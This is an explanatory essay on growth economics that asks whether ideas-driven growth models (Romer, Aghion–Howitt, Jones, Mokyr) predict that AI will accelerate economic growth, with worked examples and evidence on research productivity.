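# Does ideas-driven growth theory predict that AI will accelerate economic growth?

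## What does it mean for ideas to drive growth, and for growth to accelerate?

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. Economists usually measure it by gross domestic product (GDP) per person, adjusted for inflation. GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Ideas-driven growth theory attributes the long-run rise in GDP per person to new ideas, such as the design of an engine, the formula for a drug or a better way to run a warehouse. Paul Romer, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built mathematical versions of the theory around 1990, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr has given a historical account of where productive ideas come from. All four have since received the Nobel memorial prize in economics. Most of this work assumed that people find the ideas. AI systems now find some of them, and economists disagree about what should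 happen to growth if machines come to find most or all of them.

### Two percent a year

GDP per person in the United States rose nearly seventeenfold in constant dollars, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2015) stresses how steady this growth was. It averaged 1.76 percent a year between 1870 and 1929 and 2.23 percent between 1929 and 2007. GDP per person fell by nearly a fifth in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 the economy was passing its previous peak. At 2 percent a year, income doubles in 35 years, roughly the length of a working life.

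Nothing like this happened before about 1800. For Western Europe and the United States together, Jones gives a GDP per person of $590 in the year 1 and $1,240 in 1820 (in 1990 dollars), or growth of 0.04 percent a year. By 2006 the figure was $26,200. The earlier numbers are rough reconstructions, but no plausible correction would raise that growth rate to modern levels. Earlier centuries also had inventions. The printing press arrived between the early 1300s and the early 1700s, but Britain and Sweden saw almost no lasting growth in that period, as the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) points out. Mokyr's explanation is that people mostly knew that a technique worked but not why, so one invention seldom led to the next.

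Economists draw opposite lessons from this record. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. But in a passage that the blog Conversable Economist (2026) reproduces, he also observes that the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet do not seem to have changed the long-run American growth rate. Perhaps the economy needed all of them just to keep growing at 2 percent. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theoretical literature, argue that constant growth is a recent anomaly, that the growth rate rose sharply once with the Industrial Revolution, and that there is no reason to insist that it cannot rise again. Both readings fit the data, so choosing between them requires some account of the mechanism.

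### Why saving and capital are not enough

Saving can make an economy grow for a while. A country that consumes less than it produces can build machines, roads and factories, and workers with more equipment produce more. Robert Solow's 1956 growth model shows why this growth fades.

Suppose that output per worker is

y = A · k^(1/3),

where k is capital per worker and A stands for the state of technology. (The exponent of one third matches the share of income that goes to the owners of capital in rich countries.) With technology fixed, doubling the capital multiplies output by the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. Doubling output therefore takes eight times the capital. If a fixed fraction of all capital wears out each year, the country now has eight times as much to replace every year, and only twice the income to pay for it. The share of income that it saves has to quadruple. A country that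 saves 20 percent of its income could double its output in this way by saving 80 percent, and it could never do so a second time. At any constant saving rate, replacement eventually absorbs all the saving and growth stops.

Even this formula likely overstates how much extra capital can raise output, because it assumes that firms can swap machines for workers fairly easily. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in an earlier version of their survey, note that most estimates find less substitution than that. If so, adding capital without adding workers can raise output only up to a fixed limit, just as ten weavers can tend only so many looms.

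Lasting growth must then come from A. Economists estimate its contribution by subtracting from output growth what they can attribute to more capital and to more or better-qualified labour. They call the remainder growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Jones finds that output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013. Changes in the workforce, chiefly more schooling, contributed 0.3 percentage points, and a higher ratio of capital to output contributed only 0.1. TFP contributed 2.0 points, or 80 percent of the total. Jones attributes to TFP the growth from machines that firms buy because technology has improved, which is the right choice if the aim is to find the ultimate source of growth.

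But TFP measures ideas only indirectly. Because it is a remainder, it picks up everything that growth accounting leaves unmeasured, including gains from moving workers and capital from badly run firms to better ones. Changes in TFP growth are also hard to explain. It fell from 3.2 percent a year in 1948–1973 to 0.8 percent in 1973–1990, and Jones considers the causes still unsettled.

### Why ideas escape the limit

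Ideas, unlike machines, are nonrival, a difference that Paul Romer (1990) put at the centre of growth theory. A good is rival if one person's use of it precludes another's, as with a hammer or an hour of a worker's time. A design or a recipe is nonrival because any number of people can use it at once without using it up.

Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 1,000 bicycles a month, and an engineer spends $5 million developing an assembly method that raises output to 1,100. If only that factory uses the method, $5 million is probably too much to spend for an extra 100 bicycles a month. But if a thousand identical factories use it, they make 100,000 extra bicycles a month for the same $5 million, or $5,000 per factory. By contrast, if the extra 100 bicycles came from a $500,000 machine, each factory would need its own, and a thousand factories would have to spend $500 million.

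*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) states the general principle. To double output, a firm can build an identical second factory on identical land, with the same machines and number of workers, and reuse the original blueprint. Doubling the rival inputs (land, machines and workers) doubles output, so doubling them and also improving the blueprint more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns. Income per person therefore depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, not ideas per person. In the bicycle example, output per worker rises from 10 to 11 in every factory, however many there are.

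An idea can be nonrival and still have a price. Romer distinguishes rivalry from excludability, the owner's power to keep others from using a good. A patent or trade secret can make a design partly excludable, and the prospect of charging for it gives firms a reason to pay for research.

### Where new ideas come from

If ideas drive growth, a theory of growth needs an equation for the supply of ideas. Economists call it the idea production function, and its general form is

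new ideas per year = δ · R^λ · A^φ.

Here A is the stock of existing ideas and R is research effort, which we can treat for now as the number of researchers. The constant δ only sets the scale, while the two exponents determine how the production of new ideas depends on A and R.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort is wasted on duplication. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. With λ = 0.5, they find only 1.41 times as many, because some pursue the same discovery.

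The exponent φ (phi) measures how the existing stock of ideas affects the discovery of new ones. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, as the microscope did for biologists, and negative if they make new ones harder, as when researchers make the easy discoveries first. If the stock of ideas quadruples, the same research effort yields twice as many new ideas a year with φ = 0.5, half as many with φ = −0.5, and the same number with φ = 0.

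Because growth is a percentage, a constant growth rate requires more new ideas each year as A rises. Growth of 2 percent takes two new units of ideas a year when A is 100 and four when A is 200. Whether a constant number of researchers can sustain that growth rate depends on φ, whose value growth theorists have debated for three decades.

AI can affect growth in two ways. Machines may take over tasks in producing goods, so that capital does what only labour could do before and the argument about looms and weavers no longer holds. Or they may take over tasks in research, so that R can grow without more people. Trammell and Korinek analyse the two separately before combining them, since they have different consequences for growth.

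### Four meanings of acceleration

People who say that AI will "accelerate growth" may mean any of four quite different things. The table shows each as a path for income per person, starting from 100, next to a baseline in which growth continues at 2 percent.

| Path | Rule | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 percent a year | 122 | 149 | 181 | 221 | 269 |
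| Level effect | An extra 20 percent, gained over the first ten years, then 2 percent again | 146 | 178 | 217 | 265 | 323 |
| Higher constant rate | 4 percent a year | 148 | 219 | 324 | 480 | 711 |
| Type I explosion | 2 percent a year in the first decade, then a rate that doubles every decade | 122 | 180 | 390 | 1,719 | 27,600 |
| Type II explosion | A growth rate proportional to income, starting at 2 percent | 125 | 167 | 250 | 500 | infinite |

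A *level effect* makes the economy permanently richer but speeds up growth only temporarily. In the table, growth runs at 3.9 percent a year for a decade and then falls back to 2 percent. From then on, income stays 20 percent above the baseline.

With a *higher constant rate*, the gap does keep widening, as it did after growth rose from almost nothing to about 2 percent a year around 1800.

Aghion, Jones and Jones named the two explosions in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a *Type I explosion*, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a *Type II explosion*, output becomes infinite in finite time. For example, if the growth rate is proportional to income, doubling income also doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. In the table, income goes from 100 to 200 in 25 years, to 400 in another 12.5 and to 800 in another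 6.25, for a total of 43.75 years. Each further doubling takes half of the time remaining until year 50, so income passes every finite level before then.

Output also becomes infinite at a finite date under weaker feedback. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to income raised to some power m. For any m above zero, the formula that Aghion and colleagues give puts that date 1/(m × the initial growth rate) years away. With an initial growth rate of 2 percent, that is 50 years for m = 1 and 100 years for m = 0.5, though a very small m puts the date very far off.

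Trammell and Korinek observe that infinite output is physically impossible, as is 2 percent growth forever. But they take seriously the possibility that an economy follows one of these curves for a while, until land, energy or something else becomes scarce enough to stop it. (They also list a possibility missing from the table, that AI lowers the growth rate.) A Type II result is therefore best read as meaning that, over the range where the model holds, growth feeds on itself strongly enough that only a limit from outside the model can stop it.

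The table also shows that a decade of statistics may not reveal which path an economy is on. After ten years, income is 146 with the level effect and 148 with the permanently higher growth rate, a difference too small for any statistical office to detect with confidence. Both explosions are well behind and barely distinguishable from the baseline. The labels don't indicate which path grows faster over a given period. In year 40, the Type II economy is less than a third as rich as the Type I economy and only slightly richer than the one growing at a steady 4 percent.

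### Levels and rates

Forecasters sometimes state a level ("income will double") and sometimes a rate ("growth of 10 percent"). To compare them, one needs the number of years. If income is to reach X times its present level in T years, the annual growth rate has to be

g = X^(1/T) − 1.

Income doubles in 15 years if it grows by 4.7 percent a year, and rises tenfold if it grows by 16.6 percent a year. At the usual 2 percent, it rises by about 35 percent over the same period. An increase in GDP that sounds large can add only modestly to annual growth when it is spread over many years. Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour and GDP rises by 19 percent. Spread over twenty years, that increase adds less than 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, and it adds nothing afterwards.

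People in the AI industry mention much higher rates. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year. At that rate, income would double every five to seven years. The research group Epoch AI calls growth "explosive" only when it exceeds 30 percent a year, which would double income in under three years. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet with a lower threshold, on whether American GDP per person will rise by at least 15 percent within one year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033.

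Thresholds of this kind suit a wager because anyone can check them, but meeting one doesn't show which kind of acceleration has occurred. One year of 15 percent growth could be the start of an explosion, or a large level effect that arrived all at once, with growth back at 2 percent the next year. To tell these apart, one has to know what produces the growth and whether it will continue to. The question for ideas-driven growth theory is therefore which of the four paths follows from AI, and under what conditions. Those conditions concern how fast ideas get harder to find, how much of research and production machines take over, how well machines substitute for people in the remaining tasks, and whether institutions allow new knowledge to be used.

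## Does steady research effort give steady growth?

The first models of ideas-driven growth implied that steady research effort gives steady growth. In Romer's model, and in Aghion and Howitt's two years later, an economy that keeps the same number of people in research grows at the same percentage rate forever. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that this did not fit the historical record, and in his version growth fades unless research effort keeps growing. Whether steady effort is enough depends on φ, the exponent that measures how existing ideas affect the discovery of new ones.

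### Romer and new kinds of products

In Romer's 1990 model, each idea is a blueprint for a new kind of durable input, such as a machine tool or a computer chip. Firms use every kind that exists, and a new kind adds more to output than another copy of an old one. If each kind contributes the cube root of the quantity in use, an economy with 80 units of capital and 10 kinds of input puts 8 units into each and produces 10 × 2 = 20. With 80 kinds, it puts 1 unit into each and produces 80. The same capital yields four times as much because spreading it over more kinds holds off the diminishing returns that stop growth in Solow's model.

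The inventor of a new input can charge the firms that use it, but can't charge later researchers for what they learn from the design. Because inventors aren't paid for that benefit, a free market produces less research than would be best.

For the supply of ideas, Romer assumed that

new ideas per year = δ · R · A,

which is the idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = 1. Dividing both sides by A gives

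growth rate of ideas = δ · R.

The growth rate no longer depends on the stock of ideas, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. A subsidy that permanently doubles their number permanently doubles the growth rate. Economists call models with this property fully endogenous.

Romer acknowledged the importance of this assumption, writing that "linearity in A is what makes unbounded growth possible" (quoted in Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*). If a larger stock of ideas made discovery harder, growth would stall. He considered this possibility but saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

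### Aghion and Howitt and creative destruction

Romer's new inputs are used alongside the old ones, but in Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, each new product replaces the previous one, a process the economist Joseph Schumpeter had named creative destruction. Each innovation improves quality by a fixed percentage. The innovator takes over the market and earns a profit until someone else makes the next improvement.

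Innovations arrive at random, at an average rate proportional to the number of researchers. If each one raises productivity by 10 percent and one arrives every five years, productivity grows by about 1.9 percent a year. With twice as many researchers, one arrives every two and a half years and productivity grows by about 3.9 percent a year. Each 10 percent gain is no harder to find than the last, so φ is again 1 and growth depends only on R.

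Where this model departs from Romer's is on whether firms do too little research. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year from a surgical robot, and a rival designs one that is 10 percent better. The rival can take the whole $50 million, though hospitals gain only a 10 percent improvement. Aghion and Howitt called this business stealing, and it can lead firms to spend more on research than the results are worth to society. Other forces push the opposite way. Later innovators build on the robot for free, and a firm that expects to lose its market quickly has less reason to invest in the first place. (For that last reason, Aghion and colleagues note that AI could even slow growth, if it makes business stealing worse while some steps of research still need people.)

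### Jones's objection

Both models imply that an economy with more researchers grows faster. But Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that research effort in the industrialized countries had risen for decades while growth rates stayed about the same or fell. By a later measurement, American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. If λ = 1 and φ = 1, an increase of that size would have raised a growth rate of 2 percent a year to 46 percent.

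Jones kept most of Romer's model and let φ be less than 1. Dividing the general idea production function by A gives

growth rate of ideas = δ · R^λ / A^(1−φ).

If φ is below 1, the exponent 1 − φ is positive, and a growing stock of ideas drags down the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain. Growth stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. When research effort grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. When ideas grow at rate g, the bottom grows at (1 − φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

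g = λn / (1 − φ).

With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, research effort that grows by 1 percent a year supports idea growth of 2 percent. With φ = −2, the same 2 percent requires research effort to grow by 6 percent a year. In either case, if n is zero, long-run growth is zero too. When φ is positive, as in the first case, old ideas make new ones easier to find, but not by enough to sustain a constant percentage growth rate, which requires more new ideas every year. Jones called this result semi-endogenous growth. Growth still comes from deliberate research, but its long-run rate depends on how fast research effort can grow, and so ultimately on population growth.

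How quickly growth would fade depends on φ. Suppose an economy's ideas grow by 2 percent a year and its research effort is then frozen. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, growth falls to 1 percent after about 17 years and to half a percent after 50. With φ = 0.8, growth takes 250 years to fall to 1 percent, so it would be hard to distinguish this economy from Romer's using a few decades of data. With φ above 1, growth would speed up even with research effort frozen. Fully endogenous growth requires φ to equal exactly 1, which critics regard as an implausible coincidence, but a φ slightly below 1 would have nearly the same consequences for a very long time.

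The semi-endogenous model also implies that past growth can be a poor guide to future growth, because some of its sources are temporary. A country can raise research effort by sending a larger share of people to university or moving a larger share of workers into laboratories, but neither share can exceed 100 percent. Jones attributes more than 80 percent of American growth since 1950 to such temporary sources, including better matching of people to jobs. He concludes that growth could slow markedly once they run out.

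### A tenfold increase in research

Suppose research effort rises tenfold overnight and λ = 1. In the first economy below, φ = 1, and research effort is constant before and after the jump. In the second, φ = −2, and research effort grows by 6 percent a year before and after the jump. Before the jump, the stock of ideas grew by 2 percent a year in both economies. The stock of ideas is shown relative to what it would have been without the jump.

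| Years after the jump | Growth rate, φ = 1 | Stock of ideas, φ = 1 | Growth rate, φ = −2 | Stock of ideas, φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.20 | 13.1% | 1.15 |
| 5 | 20% | 2.46 | 6.0% | 1.49 |
| 10 | 20% | 6.05 | 4.0% | 1.72 |
| 20 | 20% | 36.6 | 2.7% | 1.94 |
| 50 | 20% | 8,103 | 2.1% | 2.12 |

At first the two economies are identical. With φ = 1, growth is permanently ten times faster. With φ = −2, the extra discoveries make further discovery harder, so growth falls back towards 2 percent. The stock of ideas settles at about 2.15 times (the cube root of 10) the level it would otherwise have reached. In general, when φ < 1, multiplying research effort by X eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by X^(λ/(1−φ)).

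This is a level effect, though a large one. An economy growing at 2 percent would need nearly 40 years to gain as much. Half of the increase comes within about seven years, so growth would be unusually fast for a decade or so even if it must eventually return to its old rate.

### Measuring research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) is the most thorough attempt to test whether steady research effort gives steady growth. Their 2017 working paper of the same title sets out the calculations. The test uses research productivity, which is the growth rate of ideas divided by the number of effective researchers. In the Romer and Aghion–Howitt models, this ratio is the constant δ. If it falls, steady research effort does not give steady growth.

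For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues measured the growth rate of ideas by TFP growth in each decade. To measure research effort, they started with investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, books and films. They then divided this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If those earnings are $100,000, a budget of $100 million counts as 1,000 researchers, whether it goes on salaries or microscopes. Salaries rise faster than consumer prices as the economy gets richer, so a laboratory with an unchanged staff needs a larger real budget every year. Dividing by consumer prices would have wrongly counted that increase as extra research effort.

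The table gives their main results. The last column converts their estimates into φ, assuming λ = 1. They did not calculate φ for medicine, where they measured research output in drugs or years of life rather than as a growth rate.

| Area | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Years to halve | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 13 | −2.4 |
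| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 10 | 0.8 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7 | −6.2 |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold | 11 | −5.8 |
| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | up 11-fold | down 4-fold | 21 | −1.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold | 20 | – |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold | 10 | – |

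In the economy as a whole, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year, for a total decline by a factor of 41. Most of the decline reflects a rise in research effort without a matching rise in growth. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of 2. To keep growth constant, the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years.

Even in absolute terms, the output of ideas per researcher fell about 13-fold over the period. The fall is larger when output is measured as a percentage growth rate, because 1 percent of a large stock of ideas is more than 1 percent of a small one. But TFP only about tripled, so this makes the fall only about three times larger. When λ = 1, absolute output per researcher is proportional to A^φ, so its fall is a sign that φ is negative and not merely below 1.

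Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by 35 percent a year. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but φ is much closer to 1 for chips. Each 1 percent increase in chip density lowered research productivity by only about 0.2 percent, while each 1 percent increase in economy-wide TFP lowered it by more than 3 percent. Research productivity still fell faster for chips because companies increased density so quickly. They probably did so because better chips are useful almost everywhere.

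Average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year with no acceleration. The estimates of research productivity for crops depend more on what counts as research. Including research on pesticides and herbicides along with research on seeds shrinks the decline for corn from 52-fold to 12-fold and turns the decline for cotton into a slight rise, the only rise among the crop results.

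For diseases, Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by falling mortality and measured research effort by the number of scientific publications. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. Publication counts are the weakest of their measures of effort, since scientists may publish more papers without doing more research. When they counted all cancer publications instead of only clinical trials, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. Productivity had also risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a young field may get easier before it gets harder.

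They also examined listed American companies that report R&D, because case studies might be unrepresentative, and used growth in sales, employment or stock market value as a rough measure of new ideas. Research productivity fell by about 9 percent a year on average, and fewer than one company in twenty kept it roughly constant. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) repeated the analysis with three decades of company data from China and Germany and found the same pattern.

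### Why might discovery get harder?

In 2012, before Bloom and colleagues measured the problem, the analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of R&D, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total decline of about 80-fold. They named the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

Some of their explanations have little to do with a shortage of undiscovered cures. They called one the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new ulcer drug must compete with cheap generic versions of good old ones, much as a songwriter would struggle if every old Beatles album were free and nobody tired of listening to it. Regulators also demand more evidence after each scandal and seldom relax those demands later. Another possible cause is that companies keep quiet about their failures, so rivals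 repeat them. A λ below 1 represents this kind of waste. The decline has also partly reversed. The online appendix to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues 2019) shows research productivity for new drugs down 11-fold by 2007 but only 5-fold by 2014.

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Jones of the models above), proposed a more general reason in 2009, which he called the burden of knowledge. Researchers have to learn what is already known in a field before they can add to it. As the field grows, they either train for longer or specialize more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in teams. Jones found that inventors were older when they first patented and that research teams had grown. If the average scientist starts original work at 30 instead of 25 and stops at 65, a research career shrinks by an eighth, from 40 years to 35.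 That is small next to a 41-fold decline, so longer training alone explains little of it. Most of the burden would have to come through specialization, which is much harder to measure. The burden also depends on how people learn, and Joel Mokyr has responded to such pessimism by arguing that better tools extend what researchers can reach.

Robert Gordon is pessimistic about the inventions that remain. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing changed almost every part of daily life, and could do so only once. Computers and the internet changed a narrower part, mainly communication and entertainment. He regarded the fast productivity growth of 1996–2004 as temporary and expected growth to return, at best, to the slower pace of 1973–1996. He also cited an ageing population, stalled progress in education,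 rising inequality and public debt as reasons for pessimism.

Gordon makes a strong case that the inventions of the late nineteenth century were unusually important, but we can't infer from history that nothing as important is left to discover. The evidence that research productivity is falling doesn't depend on his forecast, or on American growth having slowed.

### Are these the right measurements?

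TFP reflects much that has nothing to do with ideas, and it may miss improvements that people get for free, such as online maps. But ordinary mismeasurement can't explain the apparent fall in research productivity. If statisticians had missed 1 percentage point of growth in every decade, the trend would hardly change. For research productivity to have stayed constant, they would need to have missed a 23-fold rise in the growth rate.

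A more serious possibility is that researchers find as many ideas as ever, but something else prevents those ideas from raising output. Fort and colleagues tested this with confidential Census Bureau records on American companies from 1977 to 2021, linked to each company's patents. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose, as did patents that other companies cited and patents that broke new ground. Growth in a company's patents was still associated with growth in its sales per worker, about as strongly as before or more so. The growth that remained after accounting for patents weakened. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now benefit less from one another's ideas, and they mention regulation and market structure as other possible causes.

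They also help explain why earlier studies found a decline. Among listed companies alone, patents per dollar of R&D fell. But manufacturers' share of patents dropped from more than half in the 1970s to less than a third in the 2010s, and listed companies accounted for a shrinking part of the total.

These findings weaken the claim that discovery has become harder, but they do not support Romer's model. Suppose each patent is one idea and λ = 1. If patents per researcher stayed constant forever, φ would be 0, and steady research effort would still produce fading growth. For φ to equal 1, patents per researcher would have to rise in proportion to the total stock of ideas. Patents also represent only some of the ideas in an economy, and companies' reasons for seeking them have changed over 45 years.

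Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, object to the definition of research productivity, mainly with evidence from American farming. They accept that research effort has risen much faster than productivity, but argue that this shows falling research productivity only if one already believes that growth should be proportional to the number of researchers. Suppose the same number of plant breeders add two bushels an acre every year. Growth is 4 percent when the yield is 50 bushels and 1.3 percent when it is 150, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it has fallen by two thirds, even though the breeders add as many bushels as before. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their definition is still the relevant one for judging whether steady research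 effort gives steady growth.

Research inputs may also be mismeasured. Early statistics probably missed much informal tinkering, which would exaggerate the rise in effort. College graduates may also be less exceptional now that more people attend college, so their earnings may understate the cost of a researcher of constant quality. When Bloom and colleagues made that cost grow by an extra 1 percent a year, their estimate of φ for the whole economy rose from −2.4 to −1.5. Dividing research spending by GDP per person instead gave −1.6. When they counted scientists rather than spending, research productivity among manufacturers still fell by 6 percent a year, according to a summary of the published article in slides by Bui (2025), *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*.

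A change in what researchers are doing is harder to rule out. Market leaders may have moved towards defensive R&D, meant more to block rivals than to create anything. Research productivity would then fall because of business stealing, and better competition policy might raise it again.

### More researchers, but more products?

Defenders of fully endogenous growth have a different answer to Jones. Young (1998), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, accepted that larger markets in the rich countries had led to more R&D but not to faster growth. He proposed that a larger economy also has more products, so its researchers spread out across them. If 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, each product has ten researchers. If the economy grows to 10,000 researchers and 1,000 products, each product still has ten and improves at the same rate as before. Research productivity could then be constant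 for each product while appearing to collapse in the aggregate.

If this were right, policy could still raise the growth rate permanently by increasing the number of researchers per product. The argument requires the number of products to grow in step with the number of researchers, but supporters cite evidence that product variety grows in line with population.

This argument was the main reason Bloom and colleagues studied chips and corn. Corn is a single crop, yet research effort on its seeds rose 23-fold without faster growth in yields. Research effort on chips also rose without faster growth in the number of transistors per chip. Each product may run into diminishing returns while entirely new ones, from steam engines to gene editing, keep the economy growing. The economy-wide figures would then be the right test, and they also show a large decline in research productivity.

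φ = 1 could still hold if all of the extra research went into improving existing products, while a constant number of people invented new ones with constant success. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but know of no model in which a growing economy would behave that way. The evidence against φ = 1 is therefore strong, though it comes from a small number of products.

### How far below 1 is φ?

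The data don't determine φ and λ separately. If growth is steady, the formula g = λn/(1 − φ) can be turned around to give

λ/(1 − φ) = g/n,

and only g and n are observable. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) puts the growth that ideas contribute at 1.61 percent a year and the growth of research effort at 4.2 percent, for a ratio of 0.38. With λ = 1, that means φ is −1.6. With λ = 0.5, it means φ is only −0.3.

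The recent patent data give some idea of λ. Fort and colleagues estimate that when a company in the late 1970s raised its R&D by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent. By 2016 the increase was 4.8 percent. Both figures suggest that λ is well below 1, but they don't establish it. They are correlations within companies, and they leave out how one company's research may duplicate another's or build on it. With the ratio of 0.38, φ would be about −0.3 if λ is 0.48 and about 0.3 if λ is 0.26. A positive φ would mean that old ideas on balance help researchers to find new ones.

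Fort and colleagues also object that economists can fit any history by choosing a new value of φ for each industry and period. The values in the table above range from −6.2 for corn to 0.8 for chips, which supports this objection. A single φ for the whole economy averages over fields that behave very differently, and it could change as some fields grow and others shrink.

If φ is very low, innovation could alternate between fast and slow periods even when research effort grows steadily. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) study this possibility in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, using a model in which old knowledge also goes out of date. When knowledge runs ahead of its long-run path, discovery becomes so difficult that new ideas no longer replace the obsolete ones. The stock of knowledge shrinks, discovery becomes easy again, and the economy overshoots in the other direction.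 But they chose their numbers to test the limits of the model, not to match any real economy.

The formula for the size of a level effect uses φ and λ only through the ratio λ/(1 − φ), so it matters less here that the two are hard to separate. The whole-economy estimates here put the ratio between 0.29 and 0.4, so a permanent tenfold increase in research effort would eventually multiply the stock of ideas by 2.0 to 2.5. The value of λ still affects the path to that new level. Growth jumps tenfold at the start if λ = 1 but only triples if λ = 0.48, in which case the economy takes about twice as long to get there.

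## What did Mokyr say made growth last?

The growth models treat all knowledge as a single stock, A, and represent the effect of old ideas on new ones by a single number, φ. Joel Mokyr distinguished knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to make things, and argued that growth began to last when progress in each started to produce progress in the other. One can read his account as explaining why φ might have been low for most of history and then risen.

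### Inventions that led nowhere

Europe's economies grew slowly before 1750. In *Long-term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, Mokyr (2004) cites estimates of 0.13 percent a year for Western Europe between 1000 and 1500, and about 0.28 percent for Britain and the Netherlands between 1500 and 1820. He attributes most of this growth to trade and better institutions. When roads are safe and courts enforce contracts, each region can specialize in what it does best. But these gains eventually run out, and a trading city's wealth also gave its neighbours a reason to attack it. Armies repeatedly plundered the southern Netherlands after 1570. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, Mokyr (2005) points out that Venice and the Dutch Republic were both long past their peak by 1800.

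These economies had plenty of new technology, but it did not rescue them. The fifteenth century produced the printing press, the three-masted ship and cast iron, but each settled into a standard design and saw few improvements after that. Mokyr (2007), in *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic growth*, thinks the Industrial Revolution could easily have ended the same way. He imagines a Europe that switches from wool to cotton, adopts the cheap wrought iron and stationary steam engines of 1800, and then stays with them. The Industrial Revolution would then have been only a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in income rather than lasting growth.

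Instead, a second wave of inventions followed after about 1820, including an automatic spinning machine, a furnace that saved fuel by using heated air, and the railway locomotive. British income per person grew by around 1.1 percent a year after 1830, though by recent calculations TFP accounts for only about a third of that. Mokyr therefore wants to explain the second wave more than the first.

Mokyr's answer starts from the distinction between macroinventions and microinventions, which he drew in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) and Nuvolari reviews in *Innovation as economic history* (2026). A *macroinvention* is a radical new idea without a clear precedent, such as the first steam engine. A *microinvention* is a small step that improves an existing technique or adapts it to a new use, such as a valve that saves coal. Macroinventions depend a lot on luck and respond only weakly to prices, while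 microinventions respond to markets and produce most of the gains in productivity. Medieval Europe produced macroinventions, but a long run of microinventions seldom followed.

### Knowing how and knowing why

Mokyr's term *useful knowledge* means knowledge of nature that people can use in production. He divides it into *propositional knowledge*, which covers what is true of nature and why, and *prescriptive knowledge*, which consists of instructions for doing something. Astronomers added to propositional knowledge when they discovered Neptune, which already existed, and Rudolf Diesel added to prescriptive knowledge when he invented his engine. Propositional knowledge includes science, but also the direction of the trade winds, how crops respond to manure, and much else that farmers and craftsmen knew long before anyone could explain it.

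A technique's *epistemic base* is the propositional knowledge that explains why it works. At its narrowest, the base is just the fact that the technique works. An epistemic base need not be true. People drained swamps to get rid of the "bad air" that they blamed for malaria, and this worked, although it was mosquitoes that spread the disease.

People can invent things from a narrow base of knowledge, but improving them is slow and expensive. Suppose a recipe for steel has six features that might matter, from the type of ore to the length of heating, and each can take five values. That makes 15,625 combinations to try. A steelmaker who knows which two features matter has only 25. Knowledge of nature also lets people rule out what cannot work. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, but by the nineteenth century chemists knew it couldn't work. For these reasons, Mokyr (2002) argues in *Useful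 Knowledge as an Evolving System* that inventions with narrow bases tend to stop improving soon after they appear.

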